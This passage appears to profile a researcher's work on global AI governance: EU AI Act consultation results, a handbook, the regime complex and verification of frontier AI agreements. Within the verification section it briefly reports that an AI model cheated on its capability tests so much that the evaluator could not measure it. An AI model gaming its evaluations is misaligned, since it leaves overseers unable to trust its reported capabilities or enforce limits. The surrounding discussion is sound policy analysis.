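|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored lower than every other group on both measures, as the researchers had predicted. The differences were statistically significant but fairly modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses scored 0.68 points lower than NGOs on concern and 0.54 points lower on stringency. The type of actor explained less than a fifth of the variation between respondents, so members of the same group often disagreed. Because so many answers were close to the maximum, the scale may also have hidden differences among the strongest supporters of regulation.

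Written comments are consistent with this. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities. PICUM, an NGO that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, worried about AI in policing and immigration control and wanted outside experts rather than the companies to check compliance.

About a quarter of the businesses were technology companies or their associations. They scored 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, but the difference was significant only at the weaker 10 percent level. (The appendix gives this figure the opposite sign, apparently because someone reversed a label.) On stringency they scored 4.06, against 4.22 for other businesses, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues concluded that technology companies want rules as strict as other businesses do, possibly because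 they value predictability. But a sample of about 50 such respondents is too small to rule out a real difference.

To compare countries, the researchers used the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which covers factors such as the number of AI companies and start-up funding. From the lowest score on this index to the highest, businesses' predicted concern fell from about 4.1 to 3.8, and their predicted stringency score from 4.4 to 4.1. Other groups' predicted scores rose. Based on the published coefficients, the gap in concern between businesses and everyone else grew from about 0.3 points to 0.9.

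The researchers considered both hypotheses about the AI sector confirmed. Only the result for concern was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the evidence that a strong AI sector also widens the disagreement over regulation is weaker. Both results depend on comparing a small number of countries, only 13 of which had five or more replies.

### Limits of the consultation data

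The respondents chose to reply rather than being selected at random, and organizations with no office in Brussels or no interest in technical policy may not have replied. The results did not change when the researchers excluded groups based in Belgium, but the views of organizations that never replied remain unknown. Tallberg and colleagues were therefore cautious about applying their findings beyond the participants.

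Respondents also knew that the Commission would read their answers. A company might support regulation in public and lobby against particular rules elsewhere. In June 2023 about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for a less strict law, although businesses had given most of the proposed requirements high scores three years earlier. Businesses may have changed their views, or they may find it easier to support a general principle than a specific legal duty.

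The greatest limitation is that the consultation closed more than two years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and respondents had only a policy paper to comment on. Their answers therefore contain little about the rules for generative AI, which became part of the final law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those rules by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026).

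### Advice to Swedish policymakers

Lundgren and Tallberg also wrote for readers outside universities. On November 1, 2023, they published an op-ed in the Swedish business newspaper *Dagens Industri*, "Så kan EU forma den globala regleringen av AI" ("How the EU can shape the global regulation of AI"). In their February 2024 analysis for SIEPS, a Swedish institute for research on European policy, they wrote that the AI Act could become an international standard if companies and governments outside Europe saw advantages in adopting its rules to operate in the EU market.

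This possibility, often called the Brussels effect, is uncertain. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* cautions against overestimating the law's global impact, because the EU's ability to set rules for others depends on more than the size of its market. Csernatoni (2025) warns in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's recent move towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a source of international norms.

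Most of the SIEPS analysis concerned the consultation. Lundgren and Tallberg told policymakers that the AI Act met a demand shared by businesses and civil society, which disagreed mainly about how strict it should be. Respondents who worried more about AI tended to want stricter rules, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two indices (1 would be a perfect match).

They also identified areas where the two sides might work together. Businesses gave the most support to rules on liability and safety and to information about what a system is for, and their views on these points were relatively close to those of the other groups. They were much less interested in strict rules on record-keeping, training data and human oversight. Among the concerns about AI, businesses and other groups agreed most about discrimination.

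EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI Act two months earlier, so this advice was more useful for implementing the law than for deciding its contents. Lundgren and Tallberg thought support from non-state actors would probably be crucial to making the regulation effective and legitimate. They ended by asking how policymakers could give businesses the room to innovate that they wanted while also satisfying the groups that wanted more protection, but did not recommend a particular balance.

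## The Handbook and the projects on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

In their 2023 agenda, Tallberg and colleagues named mapping the international rules on AI as a priority for researchers. Lundgren then worked on two publications that help map these rules, an edited book and an article on the regime complex. His newest projects focus more narrowly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

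### The Handbook

Furendal and Lundgren (2026) edited the *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which has 24 chapters by 37 contributors. Five of the six members of the WASP-HS project wrote for it, but they wrote only four of the chapters. Lundgren himself wrote only the introduction, with Furendal.

*Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren 2026) defines global governance as the formal and informal arrangements that organize collective action beyond the nation state. These include norms, networks and practices as well as institutions. It defines AI as computational systems that can do tasks that typically require human intelligence. The book is about how cross-border cooperation and regulation shape the development, use and consequences of such systems.

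Both definitions are broad. Governance can include a treaty, a technical standard or a habit shared by programmers, and AI includes simple translation programs as well as frontier models. This leaves room for six chapters on particular countries, regions and national strategies, and for others on work, autonomous weapons and greenwashing. It also makes it harder to say what falls outside the field. For example, a government that restricts exports of AI chips affects AI abroad without cooperating with anyone.

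The contributors approach this problem differently. Tallberg (2026), in *Theorizing global AI governance*, argues that researchers must draw the field's boundaries before they can map it. Hendrik Schopmans called his chapter "The global governance of … what exactly?", and his subtitle refers to experts, knowledge and the "contested making" of AI governance. The boundary affects what a researcher finds, since a narrow one leaves out older rules on data and online platforms, as Veale's argument implied.

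Another open question is who governs AI. Michal Natorski's chapter covers multilateralism, or cooperation among several states. Terrence Chapman writes about technology companies, and Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling write about the values and power of AI developers. Companies and NGOs now take part in many international discussions on AI, but governments still make the main decisions about the agenda, the commitments and how to carry them out. Developers have a different kind of power because they decide how a system behaves before any government sees it.

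Furendal and Lundgren combined empirical chapters, which describe and explain existing governance, with normative ones, which use philosophy to judge it. A survey can show whether citizens accept an institution that makes rules on AI, for example, but not whether the institution has a right to make them. That second question is one for political philosophy, the field of Erman and Furendal, who wrote a chapter on political legitimacy.

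Tallberg expects theories about power, interests, norms and domestic politics to be the most useful for empirical research. He thinks researchers will pay more attention to the consequences of AI governance once the arrangements are more settled, asking whether the rules work, who gains from them and whether people regard them as legitimate.

### More than a hundred institutions

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg mapped the regime complex for AI in "The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence", an article for *Global Studies Quarterly*. It circulated as a working paper in 2025, and Tallberg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming on March 1, 2026.

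Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe a study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg as the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. By their account, the three researchers coded more than a hundred institutions and found that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe, and consists of institutions that differ only slightly in what they do.

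Geith's conference abstract, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, appears to be an earlier version and gives some idea of the method. It defines a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and describes a new dataset that tracks international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. Roughly, scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ, density is how much they overlap, and hierarchy is whether some have authority over others.

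These dimensions can move in opposite directions. For example, five institutions form ten pairs. If the members or tasks of six pairs overlap, one simple measure of density is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. Adding a sixth institution that overlaps with none of the others raises the number of pairs to 15, so density falls to 40 percent even though the complex has grown.

The weak division of labour is probably the most important finding for policy. If ten organizations issue principles on AI, none of them may be responsible for checking whether anyone follows them. As with the output of international organizations (IOs), a count of institutions does not show which ones have any effect.

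Guey and colleagues also point out that the article maps how institutions relate to each other but not what they value, and that its data end before some of the newest bodies appeared. One of these is WAICO, an organization for AI cooperation that China proposed in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai.

To compare WAICO with other institutions, Guey and colleagues coded 15 prominent ones and scored each on its founding text or statement of purpose. The score adds up the text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. WAICO would also admit any state without a test of shared values. Of the 15, only a Chinese initiative from 2023 combined open membership with a similarly high score. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming around sovereignty and development.

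This is compatible with the finding that the regime complex has no hierarchy, since two groups of institutions can promote different values without either having authority over the other. But 15 hand-picked cases are a small sample, and WAICO's score comes from a founding statement. In June 2026 WAICO still had no charter, budget or voting rules to compare with that statement.

In his Handbook chapter, *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) compares AI with other cross-border issues and considers what this means for effective governance. Such comparisons could show what is distinctive about AI, which the broad label "regime complex" does not.

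### Frontier AI and verification

In 2025 Lundgren received two grants for research on frontier AI. He is principal investigator of "Governing Frontier AI: Linking Technology and International Cooperation", which the University of Gothenburg's *Newly awarded research grants* lists as funded by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation. He is also co-principal investigator of "Politics of Verification in Frontier AI Governance", which received a project initiation grant of SEK 180,000 from WASP-HS, three percent of what the first AI project received.

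Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. The earlier example of two countries deciding whether to require safety tests shows why parties need it. Each country gains 3 points if both require tests and 2 if neither does, but a country that drops its tests while the other keeps them gains 4. Suppose both agree to require tests, and the agreement ends as soon as inspectors discover a violation, leaving each country with 2 points.

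If inspectors discover a quarter of violations, a country that cheats can expect 3.5 points (three quarters of 4 plus one quarter of 2), more than the 3 points it gets for keeping the agreement. If they discover three quarters, it can expect only 2.5. In this example, inspectors therefore have to discover more than half of all violations to make cheating worse than keeping the agreement. They also have to discover them quickly, because a country that has already built a powerful system keeps its advantage when the agreement collapses.

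Lundgren had studied a similar problem in Syria, where monitors were supposed to expose ceasefire violations. A forbidden training run is harder to notice than shelling because it may take place in a data centre that is also used for permitted work.

Even with access to a model, inspectors may be unable to measure what it can do. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, describes a case from June 2026, when the independent evaluator METR reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities. If an agreement limited capabilities, a result like this would leave both sides unsure whether a model exceeded the limit.

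Researchers often look to nuclear weapons for a precedent for governing AI, and Sophia Hatz's chapter in the Handbook is about this analogy. Lundgren knows the nuclear side fairly well. He worked at the UN's disarmament office, has belonged to the Alva Myrdal Centre's research group on negotiations since 2023, and published a chapter in 2025 on the people who chair multilateral talks, in a book on nuclear negotiations. The comparison has limits because a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can weigh and seal, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy.

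*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares three approaches. Non-proliferation, which tries to stop a technology from spreading, may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. Verified limits on development and use would address more risks, but some of the difficulties may have no technical solution, and the paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It therefore reconsiders a third approach, an international monopoly, which is an idea from the early nuclear era. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could weaken national sovereignty.

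Better technology would not remove the political obstacles. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home.

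The two countries might still develop methods of verification together before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies research on verification and shared protocols as areas that may suit such cooperation. Both sides could study how inspections might work without admitting inspectors to their data centres.

Countries without frontier models have their own reasons to care about this, and AMC Insights uses Sweden as an example. Sweden depends on a foreign company for the strongest cyber capabilities, and a foreign government can withdraw them. Access to the models would not solve the safety problem, because Sweden would still have no say in how companies train and oversee them or how fast they develop new ones. An international agreement could give smaller countries some influence over these decisions, but only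 if the countries with frontier models joined.

### Papers on citizens and governments

In late 2025, Lundgren listed seven papers in progress, two of them on AI. In "Governing AI: Public preferences and regulatory tradeoffs", he and Tallberg turn from organizations to the public. The paper's focus on tradeoffs could help with a weakness of their study of the EU consultation, in which respondents could ask for stricter rules without giving anything up, and almost all of them supported almost every requirement.

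For example, a survey could ask people to choose between a law that would prevent more accidents but delay new medical tools by a year and one that would allow the tools at once with fewer checks. The answer would show which matters more to someone who rates both safety and innovation as "very important".

The other paper, by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, is "Negotiating the EU AI Act: Describing and Explaining Member States' Bargaining Success". It covers governments rather than companies and NGOs, and looks at what those governments achieved as well as what they wanted.

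This could provide the test the 2023 agenda lacked. Explanations based on power would gain support if governments with large AI industries did best. If success were spread evenly, as in the study of the Eurozone negotiations, compromise and trading would be more likely explanations. As in that study, a high score would not by itself prove influence.

The paper also fits into Geith's dissertation, which Stockholm University describes as a study of actor preferences, bargaining dynamics and institutional design in AI governance. Geith and Tallberg co-authored all three of Lundgren's peer-reviewed articles on AI.

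### AI and the rest of his research

Lundgren was a visiting scholar at the University of Tokyo from September 2024 to December 2025. Much of what he published or finished during the stay was not about AI. He wrote an article with Amber Bosma on how donors allocate aid in response to terrorism, and a policy brief with Narayani Sritharan and Akash Nayak on how listing the Houthi movement as terrorists affected aid to Yemen. The *Journal of Peace Research* accepted an article by Johannes Lindvall, Lundgren and Jan Teorell on the link between a state's capacity at home and its military capability. Lundgren also wrote about Sweden and the euro.

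His grants since 2024 are similarly mixed.

| Year | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The future research agenda on global AI governance | SEK 261,100 |
| 2024 | Terrorist designations and development aid | £29,430 |
| 2025 | Governing Frontier AI | not listed |
| 2025 | Politics of verification in frontier AI governance | SEK 180,000 |
| 2025 | Transnational actors in IOs | SEK 5,037,000 |
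| 2025 | Member states' influence on the EU aid budget | SEK 1,384,000 |

Lundgren leads the project on transnational actors, and Tallberg also takes part. The project is about the conditions under which these actors influence IOs. The 2023 agenda included questions about their influence on AI rules, so the new project could be useful for research on AI even though its title does not mention AI.

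Only 3 of the 37 peer-reviewed articles on Lundgren's late-2025 curriculum vitae concern AI, partly because he took up the subject recently. The first appeared in 2023, and the three make up a quarter of his 12 articles dated 2023 or later, including those still forthcoming. The University of Gothenburg still lists international organizations, conflict resolution and multilateral negotiations as his primary research interests, although it names Governing Frontier AI as one of the two projects he leads.
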